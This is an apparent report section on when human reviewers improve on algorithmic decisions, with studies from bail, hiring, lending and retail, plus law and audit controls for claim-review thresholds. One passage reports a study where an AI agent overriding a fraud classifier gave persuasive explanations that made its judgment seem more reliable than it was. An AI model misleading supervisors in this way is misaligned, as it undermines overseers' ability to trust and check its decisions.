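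## When do human overrides improve decisions?

Judging whether a reviewer was right to overrule the software requires finding out what happened afterwards. Researchers have done this for child-welfare calls, hiring, bail, shop stock and loans, but apparently not for insurance claims. The evidence from claims departments is mostly opinion. TechSpot reports that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews mentioning AI on the employer-review site Glassdoor were negative. Many adjusters say they have to fix the tools' mistakes, but their complaints don't show how often the fixes led to a better decision.

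### A fault in a child-welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing staff on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20. A machine-learning model used county records to estimate the chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. Staff still decided whether to send an investigator, but they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation if the removal score was 18 or higher.

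The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the model had scored some families without part of their history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Researchers couldn't ethically have shown hotline staff false scores on purpose, so the fault allowed a rare test.

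Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the screen, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others. Staff also overrode 34% of all displayed warnings that required a supervisor's approval, and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault.

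Staff were worse at noticing when scores were too high. Outside the top band they showed little sign of noticing, and they still investigated 57% of the families who had wrongly received the strongest warning. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the corrected score was also only a prediction. In claims work, a reviewer with the same weakness would be better at catching fraud that the software missed than at clearing honest people it wrongly flagged.

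De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason for the good results. Staff had information from the call and could open the county's data, where the missing history still appeared. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so newer employees might not do as well. The study couldn't test these explanations separately.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

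Extra information doesn't always help. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that used an online test to rate applicants for simple service jobs as green, yellow or red. Managers also had résumés and interviews, and they could hire a yellow applicant over a green one. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, which was expensive because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training.

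Introducing the hiring test lengthened the average time hires stayed in the job by about a quarter. Among 445 managers, the more often a manager departed from the test's ratings, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave. Managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above average had hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The researchers checked output per hour at some of the companies and found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

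The data didn't include job offers, so Hoffman and colleagues couldn't tell whether a manager who hired a yellow applicant had first offered the job to a green one who turned it down. To get around this, they looked at higher-rated applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the estimate for yellows was imprecise.

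Bail judges also did worse on average, but a few did better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. A points-based score estimated whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and the system recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations and 54% of recommendations to detain.

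On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The rest did worse, and nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random.

The successful judges had similar years of experience to the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.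 A claims reviewer who has just dealt with a large fraud could react the same way.

Letting only the best reviewers override the software would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the bail study's estimates were too imprecise to measure each judge's performance reliably.

### Why overrides can't be compared with accepted cases

Studies of bail have a selective labels problem, because nobody can see whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. The misconduct rate was 14.8 percentage points higher among high-risk defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice than among low-risk defendants released on its advice. This gap shows that the score separated defendants by risk, but not that the overrides were mistakes, because the comparison leaves out the high-risk defendants whom judges kept in jail.

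Comparing error rates can make useful overrides look bad. Suppose software recommends denying 100 claims. An examiner pays 40 of them anyway, and an audit later finds that 8 of the 40 weren't owed, an error rate of 20%. If only 2% of the payments that the software recommended were wrong, her overrides look much worse than its recommendations. But if she had followed the software on those 40 claims, she would have refused 32 valid ones.

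Whether she is good at choosing claims to override depends on the 60 she denied, which the audit didn't cover.

| | Claims she paid | Claims she denied |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 60 |
| Valid claims, if she chooses well | 32 | 6 |
| Valid claims, if she chooses at random | 32 | 48 |

In the first case, she found most of the valid claims, so her judgment was valuable. In the second, 80% of the claims she paid were valid, but so were 80% of those she didn't pay. Her choices added nothing, and the software should have recommended payment for all 100. An audit of payments alone would give the same result in both cases.

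Overrides are even harder to judge when an examiner denies claims that the software would have paid, because the outcomes of the overrides themselves are missing, except for the few that appeals reveal.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges, who were assigned cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others. A judge who releases nearly everyone below a given score reveals almost all of that group's outcomes. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released. Without this method, their data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

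An experiment can avoid the problem by following some overrides and ignoring others. A car-parts retailer ran such an experiment on a machine-learning tool that chose slow-selling products to remove from its shops. Its buyers were rejecting more than half of the tool's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random.

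The shops that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for parts new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. These parts had no sales history for the tool to use, while buyers could ask suppliers how they were selling to dealers, who handle most early repairs under warranty. Most of the parts were older, so the losses outweighed these gains.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite average result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that letting merchants change the sales forecasts used by a stocking algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. New products can't easily explain the whole gain, because they were only 521 of the 17,476 products.

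This may be because the merchants in the second experiment could add what they knew and leave the remaining calculations to the algorithm, while the buyers in the first had to reject its answer altogether. The experiments may also have differed in other ways, but a payer could easily test this hypothesis in claims work. When software misreads a date, some examiners could correct the date and let the software decide again, while others overturn the decision themselves, and the payer could compare the results.

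Changing a forecast does not always improve it either. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes typically improved forecasts for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually improved it.

### Information, feedback, time and incentives

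Lending is probably the closest of these fields to claims work, because a loan officer also reads a file, sees a recommendation and decides whether to pay out money. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company whose machine-learning model recommends whether to lend to small businesses and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

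The officers' changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount borrowed, but they improved the result on 52% of loans. These figures cover only approved loans, 61% of which the model had recommended refusing. They exclude applicants the officers refused, so we can't use them to tell how many bad loans the officers prevented or how many good ones they missed.

Officers did better when their notes recorded facts that were hard to put into a model, such as a borrower's supply chain, family support or reasons for a lawsuit. An earlier randomised experiment also supports giving people discretion when they may know more than the system. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Chen and colleagues report that the extra discretion reduced credit risk, especially for private companies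 without social media accounts.

Overrides are more likely to make decisions worse when people know little that the system doesn't. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared property valuations in Senegal by tax officials, by algorithms and by a mixture of the two. The fully rule-based valuations were the most accurate, and the researchers attributed the gap to the officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners.

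People don't necessarily handle hard cases better than software does. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that people and an algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex and risky ones. This is a problem for exception queues, which send people the cases that software finds difficult. A low confidence score is a good reason to look for more information, but a reviewer who has only the same data may do no better than the software.

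Reviewers also need time to find that information and enough energy to use it. Chen and colleagues found that officers added slightly less value during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. Complexity mattered more, as officers did worse when borrowers had other lenders or came from an unfamiliar industry. The officers' half hour with an applicant was also much longer than the four minutes per request that one EviCore doctor described.

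Volume targets reduced the value loan officers added more than tiredness did. Officers added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. Personal connections to a borrower had a similar effect. In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults on past loans in officers' evaluations. Afterwards, officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and the harm from personal connections and targets mostly shrank. But difficult cases and tiredness did more harm than before, perhaps because the new policy required more careful thought. The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so something else may have contributed.

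An incentive to avoid blame can change decisions without making them more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. naviHealth's targets based on nH Predict were also a poor incentive for accuracy, because they compared patients' stays with the algorithm's prediction instead of with the care patients needed.

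Feedback plausibly improves overrides, but there is little direct evidence, and none of these studies changed feedback alone. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. Claims examiners can have the same problem if nobody tells them which of their denials were reversed or which of their payments turned out to be fraudulent. But feedback from a biased set of outcomes could teach the wrong lesson, since an examiner who hears only about overpayments will learn to deny more claims.

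Encouraging staff to evaluate AI recommendations critically may also improve their decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers who received this encouragement made fairer and more accurate decisions. This approach suits staff who accept too many recommendations, but not those who already accept too few, like the Los Angeles caseworkers.

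### What newer AI systems change

The largest recent synthesis on generative AI, including language models, is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, enough to move a typical worker ahead of about 70% of those working without AI. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

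The second comparison matters more for overrides, because a payer that already has the software needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on it. That comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, and results varied widely between studies. Few of the papers can have tested the newest models, because peer review takes time. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The better results with divided work fit an arrangement in which an examiner establishes the facts and software applies the payment rules.

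People can make decisions less accurate by overruling a good system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with help from a model that was 90% accurate, and their final answers were 76% accurate. People are poor at detecting lies, so they had little basis for disagreeing. Claims investigators may face a similar problem when they have only a claimant's statement, but they can often check it against receipts or medical records.

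In a more encouraging example, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. People alone got just over a third right, and always picking the better AI for each question would have got about three quarters. The teams' final answer differed from both AI answers only 7.7% of the time, so their advantage seems to have come from choosing well between the AIs and occasionally finding an answer that neither had given.

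Recent research on fraud gives little reason to assume that people should make the final decision. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that human advisers under pressure from investors suppressed warnings about high-risk investments 16% to 26% of the time, while AI models almost never did. In these investment scenarios, a mistaken warning does the adviser little harm. A false fraud flag on a benefit claim can leave someone without money for food, so a system that never suppresses warnings isn't necessarily better.

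AI systems can also make bad overrides. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigated cases and could override a fraud classifier. The agent's coherent explanations for its overrides made its judgment seem more reliable than it was. A supervisor who approves overrides based on the reasons given could be misled in the same way, whether a person or a language model wrote those reasons.

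### Why this doesn't justify class-wide overrides

All successful overrides in these studies depended on telling cases apart. The hotline staff found families whose scores were too low, and the buyers knew which new parts were selling. A manager who lowers a threshold to shorten a queue, however, gains no new information about the claims this releases.

In the bail study, a judge can override the algorithm because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about which people are risky. If she only wants to release more people and otherwise follows the algorithm's ranking, her results will match the algorithm's at that release rate, so her overrides make the system more lenient but no more accurate. Moving a threshold is this kind of override, since the software still ranks every claim as it did before.

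Waiving a flag or clearing a queue in bulk may discard useful information, as EDD did when it waived its identity alerts. The loan officers' results also suggest that people use discretion less well when they are trying to reach a target. Evidence that careful reviewers can improve on a system therefore does not justify skipping their review.

A class-wide override can still be right when there is evidence about the whole class, and the fault in Allegheny County required one. Staff corrected some of the bad scores case by case, apparently without discovering the cause, but only repairing the database queries could fix the rest.

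## What does the law require of reviewers and of those who set thresholds?

Most laws on automated claims govern individual decisions, mainly denials. They specify who may deny a claim and what that person must consider. Few mention the threshold that determines which claims reach that person, even though moving it can change thousands of decisions at once.

### Medicare Advantage

A Medicare Advantage plan can approve a request without a clinician, but a physician or other suitable health professional must review the request before the plan refuses all or part of it for lack of medical necessity. The regulation in FindLaw's *Organization determinations* requires the reviewer to have a current licence, relevant medical expertise and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

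Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the plan must also consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, but there is no minimum reading time. A doctor who signs a denial in one second can't have considered the notes. A breach would be harder to prove if the doctor had spent four minutes on a long record.

CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) applied these rules to algorithms. A plan may use software to help make a decision, but it breaks the rules if it relies on an algorithm that determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records. A predicted length of stay can't be the only reason for ending nursing-home care. The plan must reassess the patient first, and if the patient files a fast-track appeal, the plan must prove that ending the care is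 correct.

This guidance is closely applicable to nH Predict, though it covers the reason for a denial and not the pressures on staff. Denying care only to keep a patient's stay near the prediction would break the rules. A target like naviHealth's 1% margin is harder to challenge unless someone can connect it to particular denials.

Two other Medicare Advantage rules may apply to thresholds. Since January 2024, a committee has had to approve a plan's policies and procedures on prior authorization and other controls on the use of care. Most of the committee's members must be practising physicians, and at least one must be independent of the plan. The committee reviews the policies every year and must give CMS its written reasons on request.

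The regulation is unclear on whether a threshold counts as one of these policies. If the committee approved a document that set the threshold at 75%, a manager who raised it to 95% without going back to the committee would probably break the rule. But if the document allowed software to approve straightforward requests without specifying a threshold, the manager could argue that the threshold was an operating detail. The committee can therefore strengthen its control by writing the number into the policy.

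The other rule lets a plan add coverage criteria where Medicare's own are incomplete, but the plan must post them on a free public website with the supporting evidence. CMS concludes that a plan can't use AI to shift these criteria over time. A threshold doesn't change the criteria as long as reviewers apply the published ones to every request that scores below it, but it becomes an unpublished criterion if they deny requests because the score is low.

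Plans also had to submit their prior authorization criteria to CMS by April 30, 2026, and must update them each February, according to the agency's *Part C Utilization Management (UM) Annual Data Submission*. A plan could comply without mentioning its thresholds if it doesn't regard them as coverage criteria. Ziegler (2026), in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that the government should demand more information from these insurers because AI has made their decisions less accurate and harder to examine. A dated list of threshold changes would be a useful addition and would reveal nothing about individual patients.

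### California, Arizona and other states

California restricts software more directly. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) forbids AI, algorithms and other software tools to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The phrase "other software tools" covers fixed rules, such as Cigna's PxDx list, as well as learned models. The law also covers reviews done after treatment.

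Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The refusal must give the treating doctor the reviewer's name and direct telephone number, so the doctor could call and question a reviewer who signed it without reading it.

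Health plans must also file a description of their review process with the state for approval, along with disclosures about how they use and oversee the software. They must give these documents to any member of the public who asks. They must also review the software's performance periodically and revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability". A manager who raised a threshold only because savings were too low would struggle to justify it under that provision, but the law doesn't expressly require a new filing for each change.

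The ban on delay probably does not make every referral to a human reviewer illegal. Suppose the software used to approve a request scored at 85% immediately but, after the threshold rises, sends it to a reviewer who has up to five business days to decide. On a literal reading, the software has delayed care. But the same statute allows those five days and assumes that insurers will use software in reviews, and the literal reading would outlaw nearly all software that sorts requests.

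The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after June 30, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial of a claim or prior authorization for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier version would have banned the use of AI to deny claims, but the final law doesn't mention AI, so it treats a program's recommendation the same as a nurse's.

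A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds, as a former Cigna doctor described, could hardly claim to have reviewed each one under Arizona's law, but regulators would still need evidence of how long the doctor took. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that the state no longer requires the medical director to physically sign a refusal of prior authorization, but that insurers must record which director was responsible. That record doesn't show whether the director opened the file.

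Texas's SB 815 (2025) bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", while Nebraska's LB 77 (2025) bars using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Because of this difference in wording, an insurer whose doctor glances at the software's recommendation and agrees has a better defence in Nebraska than in Texas.

None of these state laws protects everyone in the state. Federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules. Two patients in the same California hospital can therefore have different rights to a doctor's review.

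### Regulators' guidance and federal policy

The state insurance commissioners took a broader approach in the model bulletin that NAIC, their national association, adopted in December 2023. Under it, insurers should run a written programme for governing AI, including AI used in claims. The programme should cover testing, changes in a model's performance and outside vendors' work, with stronger controls where consumers could suffer more harm or people are less involved in the final decision. Confidence thresholds fit naturally into such a programme.

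Each state chooses whether to issue the bulletin, which is guidance that relies on existing insurance law. A regulator who objected to a new threshold would normally have to show that it led to something already illegal, such as an unfair claims practice. The examination tool that states piloted in 2026 lets regulators ask about human involvement but doesn't require insurers to have any.

Federal agencies have separate instructions in M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices. The memo would apply to a learned model at the SBA but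 not to one at a state office like California's EDD. An agency could also argue that a model that only clears flags isn't a principal basis for a payment.

Federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's law stands unless Congress or a court overrides it. Arizona's law may be safer because it regulates medical directors and doesn't mention AI.

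### Which claims systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and it treats public benefits and private insurance differently. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use, or others use on their behalf, to assess eligibility for essential benefits and healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. For life and health insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing.

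An insurer's pricing model can therefore be high-risk while its claims system is not. The European Commission's *Essential Services* confirms that software for checking whether a health-insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay, falls outside the insurance category. A patient might reasonably care more about the claims system, since an error there could leave a large hospital bill unpaid.

For public benefits, the Commission rejects the argument that software has little effect if a person makes the final decision. One of its examples is a system that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler. The Commission considers this system high-risk because the flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The same reasoning would apply to a model that sorted private insurance claims, but the list of high-risk uses doesn't include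 them.

The Act is similarly uneven on fraud detection. Under its introductory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services shouldn't count as high-risk, but a system that flags fraud on benefit applications can.

Some tools for case handlers are not subject to the main duties. Software that only suggests which office should assess an application is outside the category. Software that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. An agency that let its staff decide from the summaries alone would undermine the reason for that exemption.

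These examples are the Commission's interpretation, which courts don't have to follow. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association, shows that the guidelines were still a draft in July 2026.

Article 14 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override its outputs. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A case handler who risked dismissal for disagreeing with the software would arguably lack that authority. If a manager moved a threshold outside the range in the instructions, that could also breach Article 26, but a change within the range probably wouldn't.

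None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefit and insurance systems. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Adjusting a threshold that the designer meant to be adjustable is unlikely to count as a significant design change. A benefit agency could therefore keep using an older system and adjusting its threshold for more than three years before these duties apply.

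### When a human decision counts as automated

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to claims decisions by private insurers and public agencies, whether the software uses fixed rules or a learned model. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract makes the automated decision necessary.

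AK Europa objected to a European Commission proposal to make automated decisions easier. By March 2026, a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

A company can't always avoid Article 22 by having someone else act on the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the agency could say that it made no decision, while the lender could say that a person made the decision.

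The ruling could apply to a vendor that scores claims for an insurer. The insurer isn't drawing strongly on the score if reviewers read the low-scoring claims and reach their own conclusions, but the case looks much more like SCHUFA's if they refuse nearly all of them unread. A high refusal rate wouldn't prove that reviewers left the claims unread, because the software might be good at finding invalid claims. A court would also need evidence of how the reviewers worked.

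Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as a person's health or behaviour. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, provided people can contest them and get a human to intervene, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

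### A raised threshold and 150 signatures

Suppose a manager raises the score needed for automatic approval from 75% to 95%, and 1,000 requests that the software would have approved now go to review. A second program compares them with the insurer's guidelines, approves 850 and drafts refusals for the other 150, and a doctor signs all 150 refusals without opening any of the files.

| Rules, where they apply | Raising the threshold | Signing unread refusals |
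|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | May be a breach if the committee hadn't approved it | Breach |
| California's SB 1120 | May be a breach if the filed description is now wrong or accuracy wasn't considered | Breach |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | No breach | Breach |
| EU AI Act, for public benefits from December 2027 | May be a breach if it departs from the provider's instructions | Probably a breach of the duty to provide human oversight |
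| GDPR | No breach on its own | Breach unless an exception applies |
| UK data protection law | No breach on its own | Lawful only if the rules for automated decisions are met |

The result changes if a nurse reads the files and recommends the 150 refusals. If the nurse has enough expertise, this might satisfy the Medicare Advantage rule, which accepts health professionals other than doctors. The decisions would also no longer be solely automated under European or British law. The refusals would still break Arizona's law, which requires the medical director to review each denial individually.

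Suppose the doctor carefully reads every file, which would take ten hours at four minutes each, and agrees with all 150 refusals. The refusals would then comply with all the review rules in the table, although all 150 patients would have been approved before the manager moved the threshold. Some of the refusals may be right, but that depends on the insurer's guidelines and the doctor's judgment, and none of the rules clearly requires the manager to check either before moving the threshold.

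The manager's motive for ordering more reviews might matter in Medicare Advantage. Plans may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to ensure that care is medically necessary, so saving money is not a permitted purpose. A plan could reply that each review still checks medical necessity, whatever the motive. That would be hard to rebut without documents like those that former EviCore employees described.

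A higher threshold can also cause the second breach. If the doctor has only two hours for the 150 refusals, each one gets 48 seconds. These laws mostly put the duty on the insurer, so it can't defend itself by blaming a doctor it gave an impossible workload. In practice, though, nobody asks who set the threshold until a regulator notices the unread files.

### Approvals need no doctor

If the manager had lowered the threshold to zero, none of the American rules on medical review would have required a doctor's review. California lets health plan staff approve requests, and Arizona's law applies only to denials. Germany's data protection statute similarly exempts automated insurance decisions from Article 22 of the GDPR when the insurer grants the customer's request.

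Mistaken approvals are also harder to undo. Once a Medicare Advantage plan has approved care, it can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the care wasn't medically necessary. It can reopen the decision only for good cause or if it has reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. If a manager approved 1,000 requests by mistake, the plan would usually have to pay for them, whereas mistaken refusals would leave each patient to appeal.

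There are good reasons for this difference. A patient who relied on an approval can't return the surgery, and an insurer can absorb a wrong payment more easily than most patients can pay a hospital bill. But a doctor's review can also prevent an operation the patient doesn't need, and other members share the cost of unnecessary care.

The difference matters more when public money is at stake. A law requiring human review of denials would not have stopped EDD from waiving its identity alerts. The EU AI Act's benefits category covers systems that grant money as well as those that refuse it. But EDD removed a rule-based alert, and the Act's definition of AI generally excludes simple rules written entirely by people.

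### The insurers' objections

Insurers object that human review slows decisions down. EviCore and Cigna both defend their software as a way to give doctors faster answers or payments. Speed is a strong argument against requiring a person to review every request, but the American laws don't require that, since they allow automatic approvals. It is a weaker argument against requiring review of denials, because a fast answer is of little use to a patient if it's wrong.

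Cost is a better argument. If a proper review costs more than a small claim is worth, a law that requires one will lead insurers to pay small claims they don't owe, and premiums will cover the expense. But the same cost discourages insurers from refusing small valid claims in bulk.

Insurers could also point to experiments, such as Sele and Chugunova's, in which reviewers failed to catch a program's mistakes. These results are a reason to doubt that a reviewer's signature protects anyone. But California's law requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation, which gives the reviewer a better chance of finding an error.

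A cheaper alternative to mandatory review is to let software refuse small claims and have a person review a refusal only if the claimant asks. British law now takes a similar approach to many automated decisions. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so a doctor might never see the other 95% of refusals, including the wrong ones.

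## Which checks catch harmful overrides?

Few laws require anyone to check the effects of changing a threshold, so payers mostly have to do it themselves. They need several checks because each one covers only some overrides. Rereading a doctor's denials, for example, won't reveal a mistake in a claim that the software paid automatically. Much of the best-documented experience comes from banks, which also use scores and cut-offs to decide which cases people review.

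### Who may change a threshold

The simplest safeguard is to prevent people from making a change alone if they benefit from it. An operations manager who wants a shorter queue could propose a lower threshold, but someone outside the department would have to approve it. The system would record the old and new settings, the reason and an end date. Two US bank regulators asked for similar controls in their 2011 guidance on models, which the FDIC adopted in 2017 (FDIC, 2024). Under that guidance, only approved people should alter a model's code, and the bank should log every change so that auditors can check it.

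An end date limits the damage from a bad override. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 let through 160 more errors a day when reviewers were careful. That adds up to 2,240 extra errors if the change lapses after two weeks, or 58,400 if everyone forgets about it for a year. A raised threshold needs an end date too, since it can keep producing refusals after the reason for it has gone. But returning to the old setting can overwhelm the queue, so someone has to check beforehand that there are enough reviewers.

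The main drawback is delay, which can be serious in an emergency. A payer could let a manager act at once and require approval within a few days. It could also decide in advance which controls staff may relax. An auditor recommended that California's unemployment agency (EDD) do this, and the agency's *Our Audit Progress Report* lists the recommendation as resolved.

Separate approval can't catch harmful overrides if staff skip it. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Claims Processing and Payment Operations* (2025) examined how Blue Cross and Blue Shield of South Carolina handled federal employees' health claims from 2020 to 2022. When the insurer's software had no price for a procedure, it deferred the claim to a processor, who needed a manager's approval to pay the full amount billed. Processors paid three of the sampled claims without that approval.

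The insurer replied that the rule was outdated and that managers couldn't review every such claim. It then deleted the approval requirement from its procedures. The auditors searched three years of data and found only 24 similar payments of more than $100, or about one every six or seven weeks. The insurer has since restored the rule. A payer can avoid such deletions by requiring the same outside approval to remove a check as to change a threshold.

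### Testing a change on past claims

Before moving a threshold, a payer can run the new setting on past claims and compare the results with the actual outcomes. In the 2011 guidance, bank regulators recommended testing the original and adjusted versions of a model against the same real outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, the bank would probably need to change it again before using it. This test takes little work for a threshold because the claims and their scores already exist.

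The test is more useful for lowering a threshold than for raising one. If the payer in the example wants to lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, reviewers have already read the claims in the middle group. Their records will show errors in about 8% of those claims (the true rate is 10%, but reviewers miss a fifth of errors). If the payer wants to raise its threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, nobody has read those claims. The test will show that 2,000 more claims will join the queue each day, but not how many of them are wrong.

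Past claims also can't show how people will respond to a new setting. In the example, the higher threshold became the worse choice because reviewers were rushed, and a test on old records would have missed that. It would also miss how fraudsters respond when they notice that a flag has gone. A short live trial on a random share of claims can catch some of these effects while most claims stay under the old setting.

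### The tests that U.S. Bank stopped

Another way to test a threshold is to investigate some of the cases just beyond it. U.S. Bank did this for years, with alarming results.

Banks must watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. U.S. Bank's software applied rules to its transaction data and raised alerts for investigators. According to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, the bank capped the number of alerts from at least 2009 until 2014, based on how many investigators it had. As late as 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets but only 30 investigators. The caps worked much like moving a threshold, because nobody normally looked at the transactions beyond the limit.

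From 2007, investigators also examined samples of transactions from just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, staff concluded that half of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the tests regularly showed that 25% to 80% of the transactions needed a report. Staff asked for lower thresholds and more resources, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

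Half is probably too high an estimate for all the alerts the caps suppressed, because the samples came from just below the limit. The bank later reviewed selected six-month periods and generated 24,179 new alerts. These led to 2,121 late reports, about one for every 11 alerts, on transactions worth more than $700 million. Suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of the late reports, and the rest came from other failures.

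Four authorities announced penalties in February 2018, including $15 million from the Federal Reserve (2018). Some payments counted towards more than one penalty, so the bank and its parent company had to pay less than the announced total.

| Authority | Penalty announced | Amount with each payment counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $528 million | $453 million |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | $75 million | $75 million |
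| FinCEN | $185 million | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million | $15 million |
| Total | | $613 million |

The bank was penalised not only for the alert caps but also because it had failed to monitor money transfers by non-customers and had reported a customer's illegal payday-lending business years late. FinCEN separately fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations.

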